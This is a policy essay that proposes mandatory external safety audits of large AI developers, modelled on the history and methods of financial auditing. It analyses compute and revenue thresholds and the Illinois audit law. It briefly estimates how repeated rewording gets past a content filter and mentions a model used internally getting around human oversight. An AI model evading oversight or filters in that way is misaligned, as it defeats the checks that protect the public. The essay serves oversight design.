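# Mandatory External Audit of Large AI Companies: Designing an Audit Profession on the Model of Chartered Accountancy

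## How a statutory audit and the profession behind it work

A statutory audit is a legally required check of a company by an outsider whom the law recognises as qualified. In the familiar financial audit, a company's directors draw up accounts once a year, and an accountant from an independent firm examines them and signs an opinion on whether they are fair. Shareholders, banks and suppliers who will never see the company's books can then put some trust in the figures. Some lawmakers and researchers now want a comparable duty for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, with auditors checking safety rather than finances. Accountancy is the obvious model because it has about 180 years of trial and error behind it, including many failures.

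### Three parties and a yardstick

An audit involves three parties: the managers who run the company and prepare its accounts, the auditor who examines those accounts, and the people who rely on the result, such as shareholders and lenders. An audit is needed when one person holds the information and another bears the loss if it is wrong, so an owner who keeps his own books and is their only reader does not need one.

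Besides this three-party relationship, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) lists a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report as the elements of any such engagement. Criteria are the standard against which the auditor judges the company. For example, an auditor can't determine whether a company made £20 million without rules for when a sale counts as a sale and how fast a machine loses value. Accounting standards supply those rules. According to *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the subject matter must be identifiable, and auditors must be able to measure it consistently against the criteria. A bank balance easily meets these conditions, but the safety of an AI model does not, at least until someone defines "safe".

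### One audit, from acceptance to signature

Take an imaginary manufacturer with revenue of £200 million and profit before tax of £20 million. Before accepting the work, the audit firm checks that its people are independent of the company and know enough about the business. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), also requires managers to acknowledge that they are responsible for the accounts and the internal controls, and that they must give the auditor all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. The audit does not relieve them of these responsibilities.

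Next the auditor works out where the accounts could be badly wrong. The standard splits this risk into inherent risk, the chance that a serious error arises, and control risk, the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Textbooks often multiply the three to get the chance of approving bad accounts. Suppose the chance of a serious error before any checks is 60%, and the company's checks would miss half of such errors. That leaves a 30% chance that the draft accounts are seriously wrong. An auditor who will tolerate only a 3% chance of approving bad accounts then needs tests that miss no more than one such error in ten. If the company's checks missed only a tenth of errors, the remaining risk would be 6%, and the auditor could accept tests that miss half. Nobody knows these probabilities with any precision, but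 the arithmetic shows why weak controls mean more work for the auditor.

The auditor also needs a number for what counts as "serious". Accountants call this threshold materiality, and an error is material if its size or nature would change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The international guidance in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* gives 5% of profit before tax as an example for a profit-making manufacturer, which comes to £1 million here. An auditor could start from revenue instead. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities* gives 0.5% to 1% of revenue as the common range, or £1 million to £2 million here, with the lower figure for riskier companies.

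Suppose the auditor finds £600,000 of unsellable stock on the books at full value, and £500,000 of January sales recorded in December. Each error is below the £1 million threshold, but together they inflate profit by £1.1 million, which is material. The auditor can't approve the accounts with both errors in them, but he can if the managers correct the sales, because only £600,000 of error remains. A much smaller item, such as a £50,000 payment to a director's brother, might also matter to shareholders because of who receives it.

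The auditor finds such things by testing controls, sampling transactions and asking outsiders. To test a control, the auditor might pick forty payments and check that a second person approved each one. The auditor follows each sampled transaction from the order to the delivery note to the money arriving in the bank. The auditor also writes to the company's bank to ask for the balance, and to its customers to ask what they owe. The replies go straight to the auditor so that nobody at the company can alter them. Cash and customer debts are worth checking this carefully. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) mentions two well-known failures almost a century apart. In the 1920s the audit firm Touche Niven missed overstated customer debts in a client's accounts, and more recently Wirecard's auditors missed overstated cash.

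In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, English judges excused auditors who had accepted a trusted manager's false figures for the mill's stock. One judge wrote that an auditor is "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". An auditor could rely on staff who seemed honest until something aroused suspicion, and then had to investigate it fully. Modern standards go somewhat further and require "professional skepticism", which means keeping a questioning mind from the outset.

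At the end of the audit, the auditor weighs the evidence and forms an opinion, which may be clean or take one of several less favourable forms, and the lead auditor signs it. The opinion covers only whether the accounts as a whole follow the accounting rules in all material respects, which is less than many readers suppose. It gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a background paper for a British inquiry into the audit market, points out that in the 2008 banking crisis auditors gave clean reports to banks with grave financial weaknesses.

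### How much confidence an audit gives

Even a good audit can be wrong, because auditors work from samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Accountants therefore distinguish two strengths of conclusion. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states positively that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Limited assurance rests on less work, often little more than questioning managers and checking that the figures are consistent. The practitioner usually concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. For company accounts, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reserves the word "audit" for reasonable assurance and calls the weaker engagement a "review". Writers on AI are much less strict, so "independent audit" in that field may refer to either strength.

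An audit also differs from three neighbouring activities. One is *evaluation*, which in the AI field usually means testing what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation produces a measurement, which an auditor may use as evidence along with documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. It too treats an audit as more than an evaluation, because in an audit a qualified party systematically examines an organisation and provides assurance that its claims are accurate or that it meets a standard.

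In an *inspection*, an authority uses its own powers to examine a firm. CFO Brew reports that staff of the US audit regulator read the working papers of completed audits and interview the people involved. In *certification*, a body formally states that a product, person or management system meets a fixed standard, normally for a set period. A certifier may rely on an audit, but the certificate records only whether the standard was met, whereas an audit report can explain what the auditor found and how sure the auditor is.

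### What makes auditing a profession

A chartered accountant has trained for years under qualified supervisors, has passed a series of exams, and holds a licence that can be revoked. Anyone can look up a company auditor in a public register. An ethics code governs auditors' conduct, above all their independence. For instance, an auditor may not own shares in a company he audits. In Britain a named individual signs the opinion on behalf of the firm, and since 2006 it has been a crime to knowingly issue a misleading audit report. Disciplinary bodies can fine or expel members.

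These features depend on each other. A signature means little if the signer has no licence to lose, and a register of auditors is only as good as the exams that control entry to it. The features developed at different times, and their order is useful to know for anyone who wants to build the same system quickly.

### Duty, qualification and supervision: the order of arrival

Britain made company audits compulsory before it had an organised accountancy profession. In 1844, after a parliamentary committee under William Gladstone investigated fraudulent companies, Parliament required registered companies to appoint auditors and open their books to them. Shareholders had to choose at least one of the auditors. The Act did not ensure that auditors were independent or understood accounts, and *Development of the statutory financial audit* judges its audit provisions ineffective. In 1856 Parliament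 made audits optional. Robert Lowe, the minister in charge, did not want "to throw the slightest obstacle" in the way of new companies.

In the meantime, the profession grew by doing other work, much of it on bankruptcies. ICAEW's *Steps to a professional body* records that accountants in Edinburgh formed an institute in 1853 and obtained a royal charter the next year. ICAEW got its own charter in 1880. It censured a member for the first time in 1881, for advertising for liquidation work, and held its first exams in 1882, when fifteen of the twenty-five candidates passed a three-day final. So trained people were available when Parliament restored the audit duty for most companies in 1900. An Act of 1879 had already covered banks, a year after the City of Glasgow Bank, which had falsified its balance sheets, collapsed.

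The law still did not require auditors to be qualified. A government report of 1918 considered making a qualification compulsory but found no harm that needed a remedy. Parliament first limited the job to people with recognised qualifications or special experience in the Companies Act of 1947, which it consolidated into the better-known Act of 1948. From 1989 an auditor also had to belong to a recognised supervisory body, but these bodies were the accountants' own institutes. Independent supervision came with an Act of 2004, which required the institutes to take part in outside arrangements for setting standards, monitoring important audits and handling serious disciplinary cases. Britain took 47 years to go from a lasting audit requirement to a compulsory qualification, and another 57 to reach independent supervision.

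In the United States, the accounting profession was organized decades before audits became compulsory. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *USA Accountancy Mileposts* (2026), a national association formed in 1887, and New York created the title of certified public accountant (CPA), with an exam, in 1896. Congress made audits compulsory for companies with publicly traded securities in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash. Lawmakers considered using government auditors, but leading accountants persuaded them not to. By then there were about 15,000 CPAs, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. The profession continued to regulate itself, largely through reviews of one firm by another, until 2002, when the collapse of Enron and other scandals led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight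 Board, an outside body that inspects and disciplines auditors. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* traces calls for such a body through more than thirty years of corporate failures, starting in 1965.

Bourveau and colleagues doubt that making audits compulsory achieved much. They extracted the audit statements from the annual reports of 1,528 American companies and found that fewer than 30% had an auditor in 1900, but about 80% had one by 1933, just before the duty took effect. The duty added at most eight percentage points, and the companies that had to start having audits showed no clear gain in share value or ease of trading. Companies seem to have adopted audits because investors wanted them. However, the last part of the rise was not wholly voluntary, because the New York Stock Exchange had been asking newly listing companies to commit to audits since 1932. The study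 also cannot rule out that the duty increased trust in the market as a whole. Still, the findings are evidence against assuming that a legal duty is what makes auditing work.

The British failure of 1844 is the more worrying precedent for AI. Parliament required audits before there was a body of competent, independent people to carry them out, and the requirement lapsed. AI auditing has specialists but no settled licence or entry exam, and Brundage and colleagues list an accreditation scheme for auditors among the things still to be set up. A legislature that starts now would have to create within a few years the kind of institutions that accountancy built over more than a century.

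### A few AI terms

A *model* is the trained core of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly using huge quantities of data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and lawmakers use it as a rough measure of how powerful a model is likely to be. A *frontier model* is, loosely, one near the state of the art.

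During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. This matters to an auditor because the checkpoint an outsider tests may differ from the version customers later use. Besides the model, the product includes filters that block some requests and often tools that let the model search the web or run programs.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It might commit the company to test before release whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the results are bad. An auditor can check a company against its framework much as a financial auditor checks accounts against accounting rules, with the awkward difference that the company wrote the framework itself.

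### Why outsiders should check AI developers

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers should publish more, but that publication alone is not enough. Some of the important information is confidential for good reason. A detailed description of how a model might help someone build a weapon, or of how its safeguards work, would help people who want to misuse it. Financial audits have long dealt with a similar problem by having an outsider read the company's private books and give the public a conclusion.

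Published evidence also takes expert judgement to interpret. A layman can learn little from a test score unless he knows how the developer ran the test, whether the result carries over to real use, and whether anyone softened or left out bad results. A bank or hospital buying an AI system can hardly investigate all this itself, and it would be wasteful for every buyer to try.

AI companies also have a conflict of interest when they decide whether their own models are safe enough to release, because waiting loses them money and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Even without such pressure, members of a close-knit team can persuade each other to dismiss their doubts.

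Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is only indirect support for compulsory audits by private firms, because the institutes are public bodies and worked by agreement with the companies. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could expect business from an audit duty. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the point about conflicting incentives would hold whoever made it.

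Another argument for making audits compulsory is that they take money and time, so if only careful developers pay for them, careless ones gain an advantage. American investors in the 1920s could demand audited accounts because they were putting up the money, but a stranger harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack never had a contract with the developer or a chance to demand an audit. The finding that most companies once hired auditors voluntarily may therefore not carry over to AI safety. An audit duty would not replace regulation or a developer's own safety work, and Brundage and colleagues say it depends on having meaningful safety standards to audit against.

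## Deciding which AI companies must be audited

A legislature that makes audits compulsory needs a threshold that covers dangerous developers without making scarce auditors spend their time on harmless start-ups. A threshold set too low could also create a rush of demand, which Brundage and colleagues warn can encourage auditors to churn out poor work. Industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, but it is much harder to agree on how to identify those systems.

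### Where current laws draw the line

The laws of California, New York and Illinois contain almost the same two tests. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the shared rules as a de facto national standard. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. That requirement starts in 2028 and applies only to large frontier developers. Companies that meet only the compute test have lighter duties. In California, they must publish a high-level transparency report, according to a California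 State Assembly analysis.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, explains that the Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer may argue that its model doesn't pose such risks despite its size. The European Commission may also designate a smaller model on other grounds.

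The American states set a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold for companies because either one alone would cover the wrong organisations. The price of computing keeps falling, so a compute threshold would eventually cover universities and small start-ups. A revenue threshold would include large companies in unrelated businesses, such as supermarket chains. A company that meets both is training very large models and can afford an auditor.

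But requiring both also exempts any developer that falls below either threshold. A laboratory funded by investors could train an enormous model with hardly any revenue and need no audit in Illinois. A company with $100 billion in revenue would also be exempt if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. A rule that requires only one of its thresholds to be met misses fewer dangerous developers but burdens more harmless ones.

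### Estimating training compute

Training compute gives a rough measure of a model's power without anyone having to test the model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes compute as fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold also exempts small developers automatically.

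The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. It then does about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters, for a total of about six.

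Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, which is just above the American line of 10^26. A "sparse" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it has over a trillion parameters in total but only 49 billion are active at a time, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European line of 10^25. It would need about 34 trillion tokens to reach the European line and about 340 trillion to reach the American one.

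One can also estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and pass a total of 10^26 operations after about 29 days.

A developer can find out from its own records how much compute it used to train a model, and an auditor with access could check the figure against chip logs. Outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI uses parameter and token counts, or the number of chips and the length of the training run, if the developer has published them. Otherwise it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Inferring compute from scores is reasonable for research but a weak basis for a legal duty, because it assumes that compute and capability are still correlated.

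### What counts as training

Computing power and capability used to go together fairly reliably. For several years developers improved models mainly by "pretraining", in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how this helped regulators, who could see who was using large quantities of chips and energy and could roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be.

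Since then, developers have relied more on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pretraining once took about 99% of the training budget, but that industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% and expected that share to grow. The three state laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which can put a model over the threshold even when pretraining alone would not. For example, if pretraining takes 8.5 × 10^25 operations and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26.

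The wording is still open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the computing that produces artificial training data, the part of a failed run that the developer has to repeat, or an experimental technique that brought no improvement. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its everyday use might also count as training. These questions can be answered, but three states could answer them in three different ways, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the answer that keeps it below.

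*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model a little further, often for a special purpose. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's giant model should not count as a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with this by basing its test on the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on its developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

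In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an earlier version of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The legislature later replaced that version, and the present text has no such clause, so a company that distils someone else's frontier model can now stay below the law's threshold.

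No state counts *inference compute*, the computing a model uses when it answers a question. Yet models can now do better on many tasks when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model from 2024 that beat other leading models in mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models in both fields, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in these fields.

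Newer models may take less training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model was then a more effective way to improve performance. A test based only on the training compute of a company's latest model could therefore exempt the company from audit when it releases a better model.

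The American laws cover models that a company keeps for itself, because the compute test depends on training, not release. An internal model counts as soon as it meets that test. This matters because a developer may use its strongest model in its own research for months before any customer sees it.

### Testing the company instead

Revenue indicates a company's size and its ability to pay for an audit, but it is a poor indicator of danger. A revenue test is the easiest to verify, because listed companies publish audited revenue and a regulator can ask a private company for its accounts. The three states include the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer can't escape the test by putting its sales in one subsidiary and its research in another. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also defines a "person" to include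 a group acting in concert, which should make it harder to divide a training run among several companies.

Research spending is a closer measure of what a developer is doing. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. This would include investor-funded laboratories that a revenue test misses. Financial auditors already check figures for research spending, but they don't check whether an engineer was working on general-purpose AI or on, say, an advertising system. The rule would also have to specify how to treat a data centre that a company buys in one year and uses for five. The $1 billion threshold is adjustable, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say the test could cover computing costs alone.

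The number of users indicates how many people a failure could reach at once. The EU uses this number to decide which online platforms must have yearly audits. The test works less well for AI developers because a single business account may serve millions of people, an internal model has no outside users, and a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download can't know how many people run it.

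### Testing what the model can do

The law could instead test for danger directly, requiring an audit of any developer whose model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a dangerous ability may appear halfway through training. Their more serious objection is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a legal duty, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Someone independent would have to test every model that might be dangerous just to decide which developers need an auditor, and that testing is a large part of the auditor's job.

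Brundage and colleagues prefer a relative measure, at least for research and policy discussion. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, this standard doesn't become easier to meet as chips get cheaper. Anyone can run a public benchmark, but developers can train for it, and outsiders can't run it on models used only internally.

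The relative test would also exempt most companies from the audit if progress slowed, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the best model now scores 90. If the best score a year ago was 60, every company with a model above 60 is within a year of the frontier and must be audited. If it was 88, a model has to score above 88, and hardly any company is covered. A specialised model for designing viruses might also score badly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous, so the paper suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

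### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather make the company the main target of the law. They argue in part that if the law relied on compute, lawmakers would have to keep redefining a technical measure that gets worse as methods change. A company's size and spending change more slowly, and legislators without technical training can understand them.

They also argue that some risks do not lie in any one model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. Two models can also be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. For example, a company might have a very capable agent with no secret knowledge about pathogens and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also match a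 large one, and testing each one separately would miss this.

American law offers precedents for both approaches. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because development is slow and a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of financial regulation applies to the institution instead, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for close supervision.

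An obvious objection is that a company could split itself up to stay below a spending limit. *Mandatory External Audit of Large AI Companies* answers that courts and bank regulators have long experience with this trick, and that it would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. The paper concedes that a rule for the biggest companies would then be insufficient, and that it has no very good answer for the rest.

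For audits, I find no good reason to prefer a pure model test, since an auditor has to examine management, security and internal controls as well as models. An auditor also has to plan months ahead, so a company's duty shouldn't start and stop with each release. Illinois has a hybrid in which a model and a revenue figure trigger the duty, but the audit covers the developer's compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

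### Ten developers against the American test

The table applies the two tests to ten developers. "Public" means the company has published the figure, "calculated" means the figure comes from applying the formula above to the company's published parameter and token counts, and "estimated" means outsiders have worked it out. Revenue is for 2025, the year the tests use in 2026.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Meets both tests? |
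|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Estimated: GPT-4.5 (2025), above 10^26 | Public: yes | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Unknown | Public: yes | Almost certainly |
| Google | Unknown for recent models | Public: yes | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Estimated: Grok 4 (2025), about 5 × 10^26 | Estimated: yes | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Public: Llama 3.1 (2024), 3.8 × 10^25; unknown for newer models | Public: yes | Probably |
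| Mistral AI | Estimated: Mistral Large 2 (2024), about 2 × 10^25; unknown for newer models | Estimated: no | Probably not |
| Alibaba | Calculated: Qwen3-235B (2025), 4.8 × 10^24; unknown for larger models | Public: yes | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Calculated: DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 3.3 × 10^24; newer models not included | Unknown | Unclear |
| Moonshot AI | Calculated: Kimi K2 (2025), 3.0 × 10^24; newer models not included | Unknown | Unclear |
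| Zhipu | Calculated: GLM-4.5 (2025), 4.4 × 10^24; newer models not included | Public: no | No |

The four developers that almost certainly meet both tests publish too little for an outsider to confirm it. Outsiders can calculate training compute only for Chinese companies with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Those models were 20 to 35 times below the American compute threshold, although the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning and the companies have since released newer models. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so a single large training run would make it subject to audit.

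A state may not be able to make a Chinese company hire an auditor. New York's law applies to frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which arguably includes an open-weight model that someone else runs there. But a company with no office or assets in America can ignore a fine with little risk.

More models will cross these thresholds. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, though newer releases will have raised that count. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. One company may own many of these models, so the number of audits would grow more slowly.

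### Companies that stay small to avoid a duty

In Britain, a private company can usually skip its financial audit if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. A company in a larger group has to count the whole group's figures. Banks and insurers can't use the exemption however small they are, because their failure would hurt people who never chose to take the risk. An AI law could likewise combine a size test with an exception for dangerous work, so that a small developer training models on pathogen data, for example, would still be audited.

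The best-known evidence on how companies respond to such thresholds comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and auditors to report on them. The American securities regulator postponed these requirements for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outsiders. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared companies below the threshold with control groups. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can hold down a company's share price and so keep it below the threshold.

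Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below $75 million, which should be much alike except that only those above had to comply. Companies could adjust their size once they knew the rule, so he used their size in 2002 to predict which would later have to comply. Compliance raised audit fees, made reported earnings more cautious, and on balance lowered the market value of small companies.

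These results do not transfer directly to AI, where companies that try to avoid audits by staying small are more likely to limit their training compute than their revenue. A $5 million safety audit would be 1% of revenue for a developer right at the $500 million threshold, and few companies would turn down growth to save that much. Staying under the compute threshold is much easier. A developer that cuts a planned training run from 1.02 × 10^26 operations to 0.98 × 10^26 gives up about 4% of its compute, and its customers would probably never notice the difference.

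### Entering, leaving and moving the line

In Illinois the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Suppose a company already trains frontier models and its revenue passes $500 million during 2028. It first qualifies on 1 January 2029 and must retain an auditor from the beginning of April. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers below the thresholds to watch their growth for this reason. Three months is short for a company that has never had a safety audit. By comparison, a newly listed American company doesn't have to report on its financial controls until its second annual report.

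A company may not know exactly when it crossed the compute threshold. In California and New York, a developer qualifies if it intends to use the necessary computing power, so its status begins with the training run. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intent, so a developer there might argue that it qualifies only once the run has passed 10^26.

The rules for leaving are less detailed. A developer whose revenue drops to $490 million falls outside the requirement the following year, and comes back under it if revenue recovers. Accounting has long had rules for this situation. A British company generally changes status only after it has been across the threshold for two consecutive years. An American company that came under section 404 when its outside shareholding reached $75 million can leave only when that shareholding falls below $60 million. Either rule would keep an AI auditor from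 losing a client in the middle of a long investigation.

When a law uses a compute threshold, it can be unclear when a company stops being covered. The definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so one large training run seems to keep a developer covered permanently. Illinois uses "trains", so a company that now trains only smaller models could claim that the duty no longer applies, even while customers still use its old frontier model. An audit law could prevent this by covering a developer until it has withdrawn its last frontier model.

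Any fixed threshold will need changing. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the danger of "scope creep" as more models cross the compute threshold. California's remedy, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, is a yearly review by the Department of Technology. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature must pass any change. Illinois's emergency management agency may propose updates in a yearly report, but the first is due in January 2029, a year after the audits begin. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold without a new Act, which is quicker but gives companies less certainty. Brundage and colleagues mention another option, which is to have technically knowledgeable regulators quickly exempt companies that a crude threshold has caught by mistake.

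The threshold could also be set relative to the largest training run so far, so that it rises automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, but that only about 14 to 16 models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run. A relative threshold would keep the number of audits manageable, but a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. The developers most likely to have done that run no longer publish the figure, so the law would have to make them report it in confidence.

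## Saying what is audited and against which criteria

A law that specifies which developers need an auditor must also specify what the auditor should judge and by what standard. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the laws of California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their own risks and publish the results. Illinois also requires an outsider to verify those results. But verifying that a company is "safe" could mean several different jobs, some much harder than others.

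### Compliance, adequacy and remaining risk

An auditor could check whether the company followed its safety framework (compliance), whether the framework is good enough if followed (adequacy), or whether the remaining risk is acceptable (outcome).

An imaginary company promises in its framework to test each new model on 200 questions about making pathogens. If a model gets more than 100 right, the company must put a filter in front of it that blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests. A new model gets 130 right, so the company installs a filter, finds that it blocks 95% of dangerous requests in tests, and releases the model.

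Checking compliance is mostly a matter of facts. The auditor reads the test logs, confirms that the company tested the same version of the model it later released, repeats some of the questions, and finds that this company complied. Two competent auditors would usually reach the same answer, and they need no outside standard because the framework provides one.

Whether the filter is adequate is a separate question. To answer it, the auditor has to know how persistent attackers are, what the best filters achieve, and whether the 200 questions measure anything useful. Persistence matters because someone who rewords a dangerous request 50 times would get past a filter that blocks 95% of such requests with a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, if each attempt were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company might ban people who keep trying, but this framework doesn't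 commit it to doing so. Without an agreed standard, two auditors could easily disagree about whether the filter is good enough.

To judge the outcome, the auditor has to estimate how likely a disaster still is, with no past cases to count. Suppose the estimate is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Few people judge disasters by their average death toll, which here is 0.1 a year and sounds negligible. Even if the estimate were exact, whether the public should bear the risk would be a political decision that an auditor has no special authority to make.

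Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond checking compliance. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Comparing a company with others is a practical way to judge whether its practices are adequate before there is an agreed standard. In the example, the auditor could report that competitors' filters block 99.9% of dangerous requests. This comparison doesn't help much if the whole industry's filters are poor.

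### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The Illinois bill, SB 315, requires a large frontier developer to retain an independent third party each year from 2028 to audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section", according to the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly. The bill passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

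The words "this Section" limit the audit to section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, and regular summaries of risks from models used internally. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and register with the state are in other sections. Lawyers have described the scope differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says the audit covers the Act's obligations, and Latham & Watkins says much the same. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says it covers only the section on frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini says it covers only the framework requirements.

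The statute supports DLA Piper's reading, but in addition to framework rules, section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor should therefore compare the company's public statements with its internal records.

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for calling a model dangerous, the safeguards for models that cross them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The Act doesn't specify how strict the approach must be. A company could comply by setting its danger threshold very high, stating it clearly and sticking to it. It could also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

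So this is mainly a compliance audit, though the Act also requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't define internal controls. Latham & Watkins suggests that they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight, written procedures for reporting serious incidents to senior managers, and periodic internal reviews.

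The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither term. A company that ran 19 of the 20 tests it had promised may still have skipped the most important one, such as the test for whether its model would help with biological weapons. Financial auditors can start from customary percentages when they decide what is material, but safety auditors have no comparable starting point.

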